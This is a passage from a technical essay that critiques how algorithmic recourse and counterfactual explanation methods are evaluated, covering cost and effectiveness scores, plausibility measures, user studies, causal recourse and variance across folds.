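This score is closely related to the area under the curve. Kavouras and colleagues write that the area reflects the average recourse cost, but it also depends on how many people the method helps. If nobody's recourse cost is above *P*, the area from zero to *P* is effectiveness × (*P* − average cost), which equals *P* minus the penalised cost. For method B with a *P* of 10, the area is 1 × (10 − 2.5) = 7.5. The formula assumes a linear cost axis, but Kavouras and colleagues use a logarithmic one, so readers can't judge this area from their graph by eye.

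The choice of *P* can decide the ranking. On the Adult network, Fast AReS has a penalised cost of about 8.9 when *P* is 10. Group-CF helped everyone at an average cost of 10.1, so it ranks below Fast AReS and slightly below a method that helped nobody. When *P* is 20, Fast AReS scores about 17.6 and Group-CF still scores 10.1. The two methods tie when *P* is about 11.4, and the Adult data can't be used to determine whether being left without recourse is worse than a cost of 11.4.

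Subtracting average cost, multiplied by a weight λ, from effectiveness is less reliable. Ley and colleagues tried this objective for AReS and found λ difficult to tune. If the average covers only the people helped, method A scores 0.5 − λ and method B scores 1 − 2.5λ. A scores higher whenever λ is above 1/3, although B is at least as good for everyone. Assigning a cost of *P* to each person left out avoids this mistake as long as *P* is higher than any cost the evaluator considers worthwhile.

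### Pareto dominance

Effectiveness and cost have no common unit, so Kavouras and colleagues don't combine the two scores. They count how often one result Pareto dominates another, meaning that it is at least as good on both effectiveness and average cost and better on at least one. This doesn't require λ or *P*, but it can't rank methods A and B, because A has the lower average cost and B has the higher effectiveness.

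A method that helps very few people at low cost is therefore hard to dominate. On German Credit with boosted trees, GLANCE helped everyone at an average cost of 1.06, while Fast AReS helped 51% at a cost of 1.00. GLANCE does not dominate Fast AReS here because its cost is 0.06 higher, even though most people would call its result clearly better.

Small differences in effectiveness can matter just as much, and sometimes they favour GLANCE. On the Adult network, GLOBE-CE helped 99.92% of people at an average cost of 3.34, and GLANCE helped 100% at 4.6. GLOBE-CE didn't dominate, because it missed 0.08% of the refused people, or about four in a test set with 4,600 refusals. The cause may be a default setting in the copied code, which makes GLOBE-CE look for the shortest distance along its direction that helps more than 99.9% of people, rather than all of them. With a budget of eight actions in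 the 2024 version, GLOBE-CE dominated because it helped everyone at an average cost of 2.54, compared with 3.96 for GLANCE.

Dominance also ignores how much better one result is than another. The only result that dominated GLANCE with four actions came from dGLOBE-CE on the HELOC network. It helped 99.96% of people at an average cost of 11.07, against GLANCE's 99.94% at 11.24. These results are practically the same, but the difference counts as much as a lead of 50 percentage points would. dGLOBE-CE may also have used up to eight actions.

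Comparing methods person by person would fix the problem with methods A and B. An evaluator could say that one method dominates another if it gives nobody a higher recourse cost and gives at least one person a lower one, treating a person without recourse as having an infinite cost. B dominates A by this rule. The rule uses each person's recourse cost under each method, which researchers already compute before averaging. However, it would leave more pairs of methods undecided, because a slightly higher cost for one person is enough to prevent dominance.

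### Minimum thresholds

A simpler approach is to set aside results that help too few people. Ley and colleagues marked results in red when effectiveness was below 10%. Kavouras and colleagues call a result practical only if effectiveness is at least 80%, and describe the earlier thresholds as too low to be meaningful. They add that the right threshold depends on the dataset and the stakes.

The table applies four thresholds to the main results of Kavouras and colleagues. Each method has 15 results, one for each combination of dataset and model, except CET, which has 12 because it hadn't finished on the Adult dataset after 20 hours.

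| Method | At least 10% | At least 50% | At least 80% | At least 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AReS | 12 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| CET | 12 | 12 | 9 | 6 |
| Group-CF | 15 | 15 | 13 | 11 |
| GLOBE-CE | 15 | 13 | 11 | 7 |
| dGLOBE-CE | 15 | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| GLANCE | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |

With an effectiveness threshold of 10%, Fast AReS competes in most settings and usually has the lowest cost. At 80%, it drops out of the comparison. GLANCE's lowest effectiveness is 95.3%, so all its results remain at every threshold in the table, while GLOBE-CE loses more than half of its results at 95%. In the 2024 version, applying the 80% threshold raised the share of comparisons in which GLANCE dominated from 54% to 71%, although the actions did not change.

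A sharp threshold also treats nearly identical results differently. Group-CF helped 79.6% of the people refused by the Default Credit network and 80.4% of those refused by the HELOC network, so only the HELOC result counts as practical. Reporting only practical results would leave out Group-CF's low average cost of 1.53 on Default Credit.

Excluding methods that fall below a success threshold doesn't make average cost a fair comparison among the rest. If method A helped eight of ten applicants at a cost of 1 each, and method B helped the same eight at the same cost and the other two at a cost of 4 each, both would pass an 80% threshold. B's average cost would be 1.6, higher than A's only because B helped more applicants.

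An 80% threshold is reasonable for someone who wants advice that works for most people. It is less suitable for an auditor, who may care most about the people left out. An action set that helps 85% of refused applicants would meet the threshold even if the other 15% were all foreign workers.

### Limits on how much people can change

Effectiveness also depends on the largest change considered possible. With a limit of 3 units per person, method B's second action no longer counts, so B has the same scores as method A. With a limit of 4 or more, B's effectiveness is 100%. The cost curve shows effectiveness at every limit, so readers can apply their own.

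Ley and colleagues' limit of ten units is generous on a dataset with many categories, since a person could change ten of them. On HELOC, a person might have to change many of the 23 numerical features slightly, and the limit allows an average change of less than half a bin per feature. The same limit can therefore rule out very different kinds of advice on different datasets.

Kavouras and colleagues evidently didn't apply this limit, because many of their average costs are above ten. The highest is 128.0, for dGLOBE-CE on HELOC with boosted trees, and it didn't vary between folds. Even if spread evenly over all 23 features, a change that large would move each one by more than half of its range.

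The figure of 128 probably comes from the program's search. In the copied code, GLOBE-CE starts with a scale of 1 and doubles it until more than 99.9% of people get recourse or the scale passes 100, so the scale can't go above 128. If the direction has a cost of one unit at a scale of 1, nobody's cost can exceed 128 units, and an average of exactly 128 means that everyone who got recourse had that cost. A cost limit of ten units would then cut dGLOBE-CE's effectiveness in this setting from 77.6% to zero.

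A ten-unit cost limit would make GLANCE less effective too, because its average cost on the same trees was about 20, but the published averages don't show how much less. GLOBE-CE without an action budget helped only 30.3% of the refused applicants, but at an average cost of 2.1. At most about a fifth of the people it helped can have needed more than ten units, since a larger share would push the average above 2.1. It would therefore still help at least about 24% of the refused applicants under the limit. GLANCE's four fixed actions could all cost more than ten units, so it might lose its lead over GLOBE-CE on these trees under Ley and colleagues' own definition of a feasible change.

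## Other measures, and whether they match what people can do

Effectiveness and average cost suit methods that return shared actions. Researchers who compare local methods use more scores, but none of the usual ones measures whether a person could carry out the advice. In the table, *x* is a person's original record and *x*′ is the altered one.

| Measure | Score for one person | Better result |
|---|---|---|
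| Validity | 1 if *h*(*x*′) = 1, otherwise 0 | Higher |
| Distance | √(sum over all columns of (*x*′ⱼ − *x*ⱼ)²) | Lower |
| Sparsity | Number of columns where *x*′ⱼ ≠ *x*ⱼ | Lower |
| Distance to real records | Mean distance from *x*′ to its five nearest training records | Lower |
| Log-density | log *p*(*x*′), where *p* is a density model fitted to real records | Higher |
| Local outlier factor | Density around the neighbours of *x*′ ÷ density around *x*′ | Lower |
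| Runtime | Seconds spent searching | Lower |

Ahmed and colleagues average the first four over people and add up the runtimes. The benchmark by Furman and colleagues includes log-density and the local outlier factor.

### Distance and sparsity

Scaling and encoding can decide which of two changes counts as smaller. Suppose an applicant could get a loan either by moving from renting to owning a home (option A) or by changing three numerical features by a fifth of their range each (option B). With min-max scaling and one-hot encoding, the scores are:

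| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| Features changed | 1 | 3 |
| Columns changed | 2 | 3 |
| Straight-line distance | 1.41 | 0.35 |
| Cost in GLOBE-CE's units | 1 | 6 |

Option B's distance is a quarter of option A's, but option A is better on the other three measures. With this encoding, switching between any two one-hot categories adds more distance than moving a numerical feature across its entire range, so a method that minimises distance will tend to leave categories unchanged.

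Sparsity depends on whether researchers count columns or features. Option A has a sparsity of 2 if they count columns and 1 if they count features. Furman and colleagues report the fraction of features changed. Their distance measure combines the straight-line distance on numerical features with the Hamming distance, which counts changed categories. They weight the two parts by the number of features of each kind.

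Another common choice is to divide each numerical change by the feature's median absolute deviation, which is the median distance from the median. *PAR* (Sabu, S and Krishnan, 2026) uses this measure to test a network that proposes plausible counterfactuals. The measure is undefined when the deviation is zero, as it is for capital gains in Adult, because most people in the dataset have none. The PAR experiments use a version of Adult without capital gains and losses.

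Like average cost, averages of these scores usually cover only the people for whom a method succeeded. Ahmed and colleagues' formulas divide by everyone evaluated, but their results show that they divided by the number of successes. For example, the method CEMSP succeeded for 29 of 50 people on the COMPAS network, and its average sparsity was 1.034, which is 30 divided by the 29 successes.

Average distance covers only the people a method helped, so Gravitational had the shortest on the linear COMPAS model, 0.119, even though it helped only five of 50 people. The method of Wachter and colleagues helped all 50 at an average distance of 0.162. On the network, its average fell to 0.070, but it failed for 13 people. Counting each failure as a distance of 0.5 would have raised that average to 0.18. Evaluators could avoid this distortion by comparing two methods only on the people both helped and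 reporting how many people each one missed.

### Closeness to real records

A counterfactual's distance to the nearest real records is a simple measure of its plausibility. On the linear COMPAS model, CFVAE's counterfactuals were on average 0.003 from their five nearest training records, but 1.67 from the people they were generated for. A counterfactual that duplicates somebody else's record can score very well on this measure, even if the applicant cannot become like that person.

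The local outlier factor adjusts for how crowded a region is by dividing the average local density of the *k* real records nearest to *x*′ by the local density of *x*′. The local density of *x*′ is one divided by its average distance to those neighbours. If a distance is shorter than the neighbour's own distance to its *k*th nearest record, the average uses the longer distance instead.

For example, a record 0.3 from its neighbours has a factor of about 3 if real records there are usually 0.1 apart, and about 1 if they are usually 0.3 apart. The plain distance is 0.3 in both cases. The factor can be hard to reproduce. When Ahmed and colleagues reran the experiments for TReX, a method for finding counterfactuals that survive retraining, the factor differed from the published results more than any other measure.

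Calculating log-density requires a model of how common different records are, and two reasonable models can give different values. Suppose approved applicants form two equal groups, with incomes centred on £30,000 and £60,000 and a standard deviation of £5,000 in each. The table gives the log-density at two incomes, measured in thousands of pounds, under one bell curve fitted to both groups and under a model with a separate bell curve for each.

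| Income | One bell curve | Two bell curves |
|---|---|---|
| £45,000 | −3.7 | −7.0 |
| £60,000 | −4.1 | −3.2 |

The single curve peaks at £45,000, where there are hardly any approved applicants. A method that used this model to choose counterfactuals would advise people to aim for £45,000, and it would score well if the evaluator used the same model. An evaluator using the two-curve model would rate the same advice as implausible.

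Several published comparisons score plausibility with the same type of model that one of the tested methods uses. Furman and colleagues use a normalizing flow, a network that learns a density by transforming a simple distribution to match the data. PPCEF, one of the methods they test, also uses a flow to generate its counterfactuals, and two of the benchmark's four authors helped develop it. PPCEF's counterfactuals had high log-density, but so did those from C-CHVAE, which uses a different kind of generator. The shared model type therefore can't fully explain PPCEF's high score.

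The overlap between method and measure is closer in *Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* by Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan (2026). Their method, TRD, fits a density model to people with favourable outcomes, shifts it towards records similar to the applicant's, and draws counterfactuals from the result. They then measure plausibility with the original density model. TRD had the best average plausibility on German Credit and Give Me Some Credit, but not on Adult. A test with a separately chosen density model would be more convincing.

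The PAR results have a different problem, because PAR and the other methods are scored with different density models. PAR's model uses numerical features cut into bins, while the model for the other methods uses the raw values. If loan amounts were spread evenly from 0 to 20,000 marks, the density at any amount would be 1/20,000, with a negative logarithm of 9.9. With ten equal bins, the probability of each bin would be 1/10, with a negative logarithm of 2.3. Lower scores are better, so binning this one feature would improve the score by 7.6 without changing the advice. On German Credit, PAR scored 18.2 and the best of the other methods, the solver-based LiCE, scored 29.5. Sabu and colleagues disclose that the density models differ, but this difference makes the gap between the two scores impossible to interpret.

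The same method can get very different scores on the same dataset. On Give Me Some Credit, LiCE's average negative log-density was 27.4 in the PAR experiments and 10.9 in the TRD experiments. The approval thresholds differed, so the two figures probably reflect different applicants as well as different density models.

### Runtime

On the linear COMPAS model, DiCE took 265 seconds for 50 people, and the method of Wachter and colleagues took less than one second. Ahmed and colleagues argue that speed matters for a website that gives refused applicants immediate feedback. But DiCE took only about five seconds per person, and an applicant might need months to pay down a debt. The difference matters more to an auditor, who would wait almost 15 hours for DiCE to process 10,000 people.

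Runtimes are hard to compare when methods do their computation at different stages or share it across people. PAR trains its generator in advance and then takes about 0.1 to 0.2 seconds per person. DiCE does most of its computation after it receives the applicant's record. A global method runs one search for the whole population, so the time per person falls as the population grows. Kavouras and colleagues report that GLOBE-CE usually finished in seconds and GLANCE in under 300 seconds, while CET took up to 17,000 seconds on the datasets where it finished.

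### Valid counterfactuals that change race and sex

Ahmed and colleagues declare age group, race and sex immutable on COMPAS, which has seven columns in their encoding. Yet ROAR, RBR and ClaPROAR changed an average of exactly seven columns on both the linear model and the network, and PROBE did so on the linear model. Every successful counterfactual behind these averages therefore changed all seven columns, including those for race and sex. The paper's discussion describes all seven features as actionable, which contradicts its description of the data.

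Other methods must have changed forbidden columns on COMPAS too. The three immutable features take up at least three columns, so a permitted counterfactual can change at most four. LARR changed an average of 4.7 columns on the linear model, and TReX and SNS changed 4.7 and 5.0 on the network. On the linear models, ROAR, RBR, ClaPROAR and PROBE also changed all 20 columns of the Credit data and all 51 columns of Adult, where sex and age are supposed to stay fixed.

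Most of these changes were probably small. If sex is a column of zeros and ones, switching it moves a record by at least 1. RBR's average distance on the linear COMPAS model was 0.316, so at most 32% of its counterfactuals can have switched a person's sex. The others must have moved that column by a fraction, to a value such as 0.1 or 0.9, which doesn't describe anybody. Some differences may be rounding errors, because the sparsity score counts any difference.

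For these methods, a validity of 1.00 means only that the model approves the altered record, not that the person has recourse. If we counted only counterfactuals that left the immutable columns unchanged, the validity of ROAR and RBR on the linear COMPAS model would fall from 1.00 to zero. An evaluator could also restore the original values in those columns and run the model again to see how many people would still be approved.

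It is unclear why the restrictions failed. In their overview of the methods, Ahmed and colleagues list ROAR, RBR and PROBE, but not ClaPROAR, as able to handle restrictions on which features change. The benchmark may not have passed the restrictions to the methods that could use them.

In the TRD experiments, Sabu and colleagues apply a separate check. They count a person as served only if at least one counterfactual is valid, leaves immutable features alone, changes other restricted features only in the permitted direction, and obeys the available causal rules. One rule for German Credit is that time in the current job can increase only if age does. The table gives their results for DiCE, which could return up to ten counterfactuals per person.

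| Dataset | Valid | Permitted changes only | Obeys causal rules | People served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 96.2% | 43.1% | 72.3% | 59.8% |
| German Credit | 100% | 0.4% | 80.3% | 0.6% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 100% | 63.8% | No rules | 100% |

DiCE had a perfect validity score on German Credit but gave usable advice to almost nobody. On the same data, LiCE made only permitted changes and gave advice to 99.1% of people. DiCE can hold features fixed, according to Ahmed and colleagues' overview, so its settings may explain much of its poor result.

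### What studies with people have measured

In their GLOBE-CE study, Ley and colleagues tested whether people could use global explanations to detect bias. They recruited 24 participants with backgrounds in AI and machine learning and randomly assigned half to AReS explanations and half to GLOBE-CE explanations. Seven failed a comprehension question. After the researchers equalised the groups, eight people remained in each.

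Participants saw explanations of two models and said whether the recourse was biased and why. The first model's decisions were biased against women, but the men it rejected typically needed to make harder changes to get approved. The second model's recourse was harder for foreign workers. The table shows how many people, out of eight, reported a bias and how many described it correctly.

| | AReS: reported | AReS: correct | GLOBE-CE: reported | GLOBE-CE: correct |
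|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 7 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Second model | 1 | 0 | 5 | 4 |

Even with groups this small, the first model's difference of seven correct answers to none would arise by chance only about once in 700 such studies, counting differences in either direction. On the second model, four to none would arise about once in 13. The researchers built the first model to show why an auditor needs to know how many people each rule applies to, which GLOBE-CE displays. The study is decent evidence that this information helps auditors, but participants did not judge whether anyone could follow the advice.

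The survey that found a preference for small sets of actions had 55 participants, mostly doctoral students and machine learning researchers. Kavouras and colleagues also showed them results from unnamed methods and asked them to choose between the methods. When another method formally dominated GLANCE, 74.5% still chose GLANCE, citing its lower variance. When neither method dominated, they chose GLANCE 71.5% of the time. More than half of the participants put effectiveness first, and some found cost hard to interpret without knowing the setting.

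These answers show that Pareto dominance leaves out something researchers care about. An applicant would have less reason to care about variance between folds, since they deal with one bank and one model. They would want to know whether they could make the suggested change and how long it would take, and they can't learn that from averages for a whole population.

Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024) tested the distance measure more directly in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* by asking 362 participants about suggested changes. They found no correlation between a suggestion's distance and whether people accepted it. Willingness to act was highest at the shortest distance but otherwise stayed about the same. A method that cuts the average distance from 0.4 to 0.3 may therefore make no difference to whether people follow its advice.

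None of these studies followed refused applicants to see what they did. Machine learning researchers are reasonable stand-ins for people who audit models, but poor ones for applicants, because they know technical terms such as "fold" and aren't short of the money the advice might require. Even participants from the general public can only say what they would do, without having to close an account or find a better-paid job.

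### Changes that cause other changes

A common objection to all these scores is that changing a field in a record is different from acting in the world, where one change can cause others. A person who gets a raise may also save more. If the raise comes from changing employers, their time in the current job returns to zero, and a model that scores long employment favorably may reject them again.

Causal recourse tries to account for these side effects by using a structural causal model, a set of equations that calculate each feature from its causes plus a remainder specific to the person. Suppose a bank approves anyone whose income plus twice their savings is at least £60,000. An applicant earns £30,000 and has £8,000 saved, which comes to £46,000 under this rule. If only her income changes, she needs a raise of £14,000.

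Now suppose that savings equal a fifth of income plus a personal remainder. A fifth of the applicant's income is £6,000, so her remainder is £2,000. If she earns £10,000 more, her savings rise to £10,000. Her total is then £40,000 + £20,000 = £60,000, so the smaller raise is enough. Treating the features as independent overstated the raise she needed by £4,000.

The answer is reliable only if the equations are accurate. If the applicant spent the whole raise, her savings would stay at £8,000, her total would be £56,000, and the bank would refuse her. The standard datasets don't come with causal equations, so Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) ran the main tests in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* on artificial loan data, generated from known equations that imitate German Credit. For Give Me Some Credit, they borrowed a causal structure from earlier research and trained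 a network to approximate the equations.

### Changes that a particular person can't make

Costs and limits also vary from person to person. Ley and colleagues acknowledge that an action's cost can depend on the individual, on timing and on the person's other actions. They add that modelling someone's difficulties accurately might require an improper invasion of privacy. AReS uses the same expert-based feature costs for everyone.

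One response is to offer people several options and let them choose, but the options have to be different. On Adult, LiCE returned ten counterfactuals per person, all of which changed the same set of features. TRD returned about four per person, which changed an average of 2.5 different sets of features.

Budde and colleagues instead propose asking applicants, before the search starts, to mark the features they can't change. Applicants could also rank or rate the others by how hard they are to change. The method then excludes the marked features and gives the harder ones more weight in the cost.

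Budde and colleagues simulated people who could change between one and four features of the artificial loan data (income, savings, loan amount and loan duration) to see how such limits affect recourse. They compared an exhaustive search that used the true equations with iCARMA, a trained network that is much faster. They called a counterfactual plausible if it was at least as likely as the original record according to a density model. They required the exhaustive search to meet this condition but only encouraged iCARMA to do so.

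| Features each person can change | Exhaustive search: validity | Exhaustive search: average distance | iCARMA: validity | iCARMA: plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 95.9% | 0.057 | 99.9% | 88.6% |
| 3 | 79.6% | 0.070 | 99.5% | 68.9% |
| 2 | 53.9% | 0.078 | 99.1% | 48.1% |
| 1 | 22.0% | 0.077 | 83.6% | 25.8% |

With two changeable features, the exhaustive search found plausible recourse for only about half of the people. iCARMA still reversed nearly every decision, but more than half of its counterfactuals were implausible. The average distance was almost the same with one changeable feature as with two, but it includes only valid recommendations, and most people had none with one feature. A benchmark that lets everyone change all four features could therefore greatly overstate how many people have recourse.

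Using people's preferences worsened the results less than imposing strict limits did. Without people's rankings, iCARMA recommended that 85% of them change the feature they found hardest to change. With the rankings, this fell to between 3% and 4% and validity stayed above 99%, but plausibility fell from 89% to between 53% and 63%.

The limits and rankings in these experiments were random or invented, so we can't tell from the results how many real applicants can change two features rather than four. Budde and colleagues assume that people would answer truthfully, since a false answer would get them worse advice. They also suggest that governments could help people who have no feasible option, but note that this would give applicants a reason to exaggerate their limits.

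Personal limits can also change the result of a fairness audit. In another simulation, Budde and colleagues assigned race at random, so it had no effect on anyone's finances or on the model. Everyone could change two features. For 90% of white applicants but only 5% of the others, these were more likely to be income and savings, while for the rest they were more likely to be the loan's size and length. Non-white applicants then faced costlier and less plausible recourse. An audit that assumed everyone could change the same features would have missed this gap.

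## Random seeds, data splits and the reporting of variance

Researchers who repeat a comparison with the same dataset, type of model and settings will usually get somewhat different scores. The data split determines which records train the model and which people it can refuse. A neural network starts with random weights, so two networks trained on identical records can have different decision boundaries. The explanation method may also involve randomness. For example, GLOBE-CE samples directions, and GLANCE's clustering normally starts from random centres. If researchers score only some of the refused people, the result also depends on which people they sample.

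Fixing the seed doesn't remove all of this variation. Ahmed and colleagues note that the same seed can give different results if parts of a program run in a different order, or if the processor or software version changes.

### What each comparison varies

The older comparison by Ley and colleagues reports one figure per setting, so readers can't tell how much another split or another sample of directions would have changed it. Five folds show the spread, but not whether the split, the model or the refused people caused it.

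Two other studies repeat the whole experiment. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (Tan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) runs its method, DensityFlow, with five seeds. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2026) uses five random splits of each of 39 datasets. With three recourse methods, four settings per method and three types of model, that makes 7,020 runs.

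| Study | Repeats | What changes between repeats | How the study shows the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ley and colleagues | None | Nothing | Not shown |
| Kavouras and colleagues | 5 folds | Split, model and people | Mean ± standard deviation |
| Furman and colleagues | 5 folds | Split, model and people | Boxplots |
| Ahmed and colleagues, main results | None | Nothing | Not shown |
| Ahmed and colleagues, COMPAS check | 4 draws | Only the people scored | Mean and standard deviation |
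| Tan and colleagues | 5 seeds | Random choices of the models and method | Mean ± standard deviation |
| Ganesh and colleagues | 5 splits | Split, models and people | Each split separately |

The five runs by Tan and colleagues evidently used the same split. One of the models they explain is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is deterministic, and its accuracy on each dataset was the same to four decimals in every run. A new split would normally change accuracy by about three percentage points on their blood donor dataset, which has only about 150 people in the test set. The spread across their runs therefore excludes variation due to the split, but it is still considerable. For example, DensityFlow's validity on Adult had a standard deviation of 0.05.

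### What "±" can mean

Suppose a method reverses 90%, 92%, 94%, 96% and 98% of refusals in five folds. The mean is 94%, and the squared differences from it add up to 40. A researcher could put any of these numbers after the "±":

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation, dividing by 5 | √(40/5) | 2.8 |
| Standard deviation, dividing by 4 | √(40/4) | 3.2 |
| Standard error of the mean | 3.2/√5 | 1.4 |
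| Half the width of a 95% confidence interval | 2.78 × 1.4 | 3.9 |

The standard deviation describes how much results vary across folds. The standard error estimates how far their mean may be from the average over many repeats, and the confidence interval turns this estimate into a range. More repeats shrink the standard error but not the standard deviation, so a reader who confuses the two can badly misjudge a method.

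Kavouras and colleagues say they report the standard deviation, and they appear to divide the sum of squared deviations by five. If four folds reach 100% and one falls short, dividing by five gives a standard deviation of exactly twice the distance between the mean and 100. GLOBE-CE's effectiveness on COMPAS with logistic regression, 95.74 ± 8.52, fits this pattern, with four folds at 100% and one at 78.7%. Two of Group-CF's results, 95.4 ± 9.2 and 97.8 ± 4.4, also fit.

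### Why five folds are not five independent experiments

The usual formula for the standard error assumes independent results, but the results of five-fold cross-validation are not independent because the models share training data. Any two of the five models have three-quarters of their training data in common, which on German Credit is 600 of 800 borrowers. Each borrower is in four of the five training sets, so a few unusual borrowers can influence four of the five models.

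If the results from any two folds have a correlation of ρ, the variance of their mean is (σ²/5)(1 + 4ρ), where σ² is the variance of a single result. The correlation also makes the results more alike, so the variance calculated from them is on average only σ²(1 − ρ). With ρ = 0.25, the true standard error would be about 1.6 times the calculated one. Nobody can estimate ρ from a single set of five folds, so a standard error based on them is probably too small by an unknown amount.

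### A mean that describes none of the folds

On the HELOC neural network, Kavouras and colleagues report an effectiveness of 47.18 ± 45.02% for GLOBE-CE. Effectiveness must be between 0 and 100, which limits the possible spread. Five results with this mean add up to 235.9, and they are furthest apart at 100, 100, 35.9, 0 and 0. The standard deviation is then

√((100² + 100² + 35.9² + 0² + 0²)/5 − 47.18²) = 45.08.

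The reported deviation is close to this maximum. If we assume that GLOBE-CE reached only 99.9% in its best folds, as it apparently did on the HELOC logistic regression, results of 99.9, 99.9, 36.1, 0 and 0 give exactly the published mean and deviation. GLOBE-CE must have helped nearly everyone in about two folds and almost nobody in two others, and no fold was close to 47%. In the 2024 version of the paper, Kavouras and colleagues report 42.72 ± 46.97 for the same setting, which is also close to the maximum.

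The average cost of 20.4 ± 24.2 is hard to interpret for the same reason. If the program recorded a cost of zero for two folds in which nobody got recourse, the other three must have averaged about 34.

Suitable changes existed in all five folds, since GLANCE and dGLOBE-CE both helped more than 99.9% of people on average, with deviations of only 0.05 points. GLOBE-CE may have drawn poor directions in the bad folds, or there may be no single direction with four distances that works on those networks. The published averages can't distinguish these explanations, but rerunning GLOBE-CE on the same networks with new random directions would help.

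### What 50 people can show

On the COMPAS network, Ahmed and colleagues report a validity of 0.84 for FACE and 0.88 for CVAS, a method that aims to give advice that still works after the model changes. These scores correspond to 42 and 44 successes among 50 people. The standard error of a share *p* among *n* people is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which for FACE is √(0.84 × 0.16/50), or about 0.05. The difference between the methods, 0.04, is smaller than this. In the check with four other draws of people, the order reversed, and FACE averaged 0.91 and CVAS 0.865.

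Both methods had to help the same 50 people, so the useful evidence comes from those whom only one method helped. In the case most favorable to CVAS, it helped everyone FACE helped and two more people. When two equally good methods differ on two people, both differences favor the same method half the time, just as two coin tosses match half the time.

Perfect scores are uncertain too. A method that fails for 5% of refused people will still succeed for all 50 people sampled in about one draw in 13. Many methods in the benchmark have a validity of 1.00, and this test can't distinguish those that never fail from those that occasionally do.

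If researchers tested each method on a separate group, they would need about 600 people in each for a gap of 0.04 to be twice its standard error. A fifth of the COMPAS data is more than 1,200 people, so several hundred refused defendants were probably available. Researchers could score everyone available and report a larger standard error for datasets with few refusals, such as Boston Housing, where the network evidently refused only 46 records.

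Ahmed and colleagues conclude from the four-draw check that their results are stable. The spread they found is roughly what drawing 50 people at random would produce, and the check doesn't cover new splits or retrained models. Some of the main results also differ sharply from those in the check. CFVAE's validity on the network roughly doubled in the check, to 0.770 ± 0.033. On the linear model, DiCE's average distance was 0.348 in the main results and 1.245 ± 0.079 in the check. Both gaps are more than 11 standard deviations, far too large for the choice of people to explain. The settings or some other part of the experiment probably changed as well.

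### The robustness rule in the GLANCE study

Kavouras and colleagues call a result non-robust if the standard deviation is above 5 percentage points for effectiveness or above half the average for cost. By this rule, GLANCE's effectiveness was robust in all 15 combinations of dataset and model, and its cost was robust in 14. The exception was Adult with boosted trees, where the cost was 4.9 ± 3.41.

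The effectiveness part of the rule mostly rewards high effectiveness a second time. For a mean of 80% or more, the largest possible standard deviation across five folds is twice the distance between the mean and 100%. A method that averages at least 97.5% therefore can't exceed the 5-point limit. GLANCE averaged more than 97.5% in 14 of its 15 results, so it could have failed only on the German Credit network, where it scored 95.3 ± 3.2.

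A method can also count as robust when its results are consistently poor. Fast AReS helped 6.1 ± 0.4% of people on Adult with boosted trees, and its effectiveness counts as robust. dGLOBE-CE had a cost of 128.0 ± 0.0 on HELOC with boosted trees, which counts as perfectly robust even though 128.0 appears to be the limit of its search.

The 5-point limit is harder to meet on small datasets. If a method helps 80% of refused people on average, chance alone gives its success rate a standard deviation of about 5.2 points across groups of 60, a typical number for a fold of German Credit. The standard deviation would be about 0.6 points on the far larger folds of Adult.

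Stable scores also don't guarantee stable actions, since a method could return four completely different actions in every fold and still get the same effectiveness and cost each time. Kavouras and colleagues justify the rule by warning that without robustness, actions can vary significantly, which undermines trust. A direct test for this variation would apply the actions from one fold to the models and refused people in the others.

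### Declaring dominance from means

Kavouras and colleagues compare only the means in their dominance counts. dGLOBE-CE's narrow win over GLANCE on the HELOC network depends on a mean cost that was 0.17 units lower, although the standard deviation of dGLOBE-CE's cost was 8.6 units.

On the COMPAS network, GLANCE and GLOBE-CE both helped everyone, at costs of 2.34 ± 0.43 and 2.82 ± 1.06. The difference of 0.48 counts as a win for GLANCE, but its standard error is about 0.57 if we treat all the results as independent. The true standard error could be smaller or larger because the two methods explained the same models and the folds overlap.

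Researchers could count how many folds each method wins without running new experiments. Winning all five folds is stronger evidence for a method than winning three, but it isn't conclusive. If every fold had a winner and the folds were independent, one or the other of two equally good methods would win all five by chance in one comparison out of 16.

### What retraining does to advice

Ahmed and colleagues simulated retraining by finding counterfactuals for a model trained on German Credit, then testing them on a model trained on South German Credit, the corrected version of the data. They chose methods designed to produce advice that stays valid when the model changes. The table shows the results for neural networks.

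| Method | Valid on the original model | Valid on both models | Share of valid counterfactuals that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% | 57% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% | 46% |

The paper describes the scores in the third column as shares of the originally successful counterfactuals. They correspond to whole numbers of people only if the researchers divided by all 50, so the last column gives the scores recalculated as shares of the successful counterfactuals. PROBE has the worst published score, but a larger share of its originally successful counterfactuals remained valid than of APAS's.

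The test is only a rough guide to ordinary retraining. The two datasets describe the same loans, so the new model didn't learn from any new borrowers, but corrections to the data may have changed how it treats some categories. Each score also comes from one run with 50 people. It is hard to generalise from LARR's perfect result because the method helped nobody on the COMPAS network.

### Equally accurate models that disagree

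Retraining a model can change its decisions about individuals without changing its accuracy. This is an example of model multiplicity, where several equally accurate models disagree about individuals. If two models each misclassify 200 of 1,000 people, both are 80% accurate, but they disagree about 400 people if none of their mistakes coincide.

Tan and colleagues tested counterfactuals on seven types of model with similar accuracy, including boosted trees, a neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier. On COMPAS, for example, accuracy ranged from 65.0% to 68.3%. Their validity score is the average share of the seven models that predict the favourable outcome for the altered record. DensityFlow searches for records in regions with many real people who had the favourable outcome, because the models' predictions tend to match there.

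| Dataset | DensityFlow | Best of the four other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | 0.901 ± 0.052 | 0.752 ± 0.010 |
| COMPAS | 0.729 ± 0.067 | 0.610 ± 0.006 |
| HELOC | 0.757 ± 0.035 | 0.765 ± 0.016 |

Even on COMPAS, where DensityFlow had a clear lead, about two of the seven models, on average, would reject each counterfactual it produced. A benchmark that tests each counterfactual only on the model used to find it can't reveal this.

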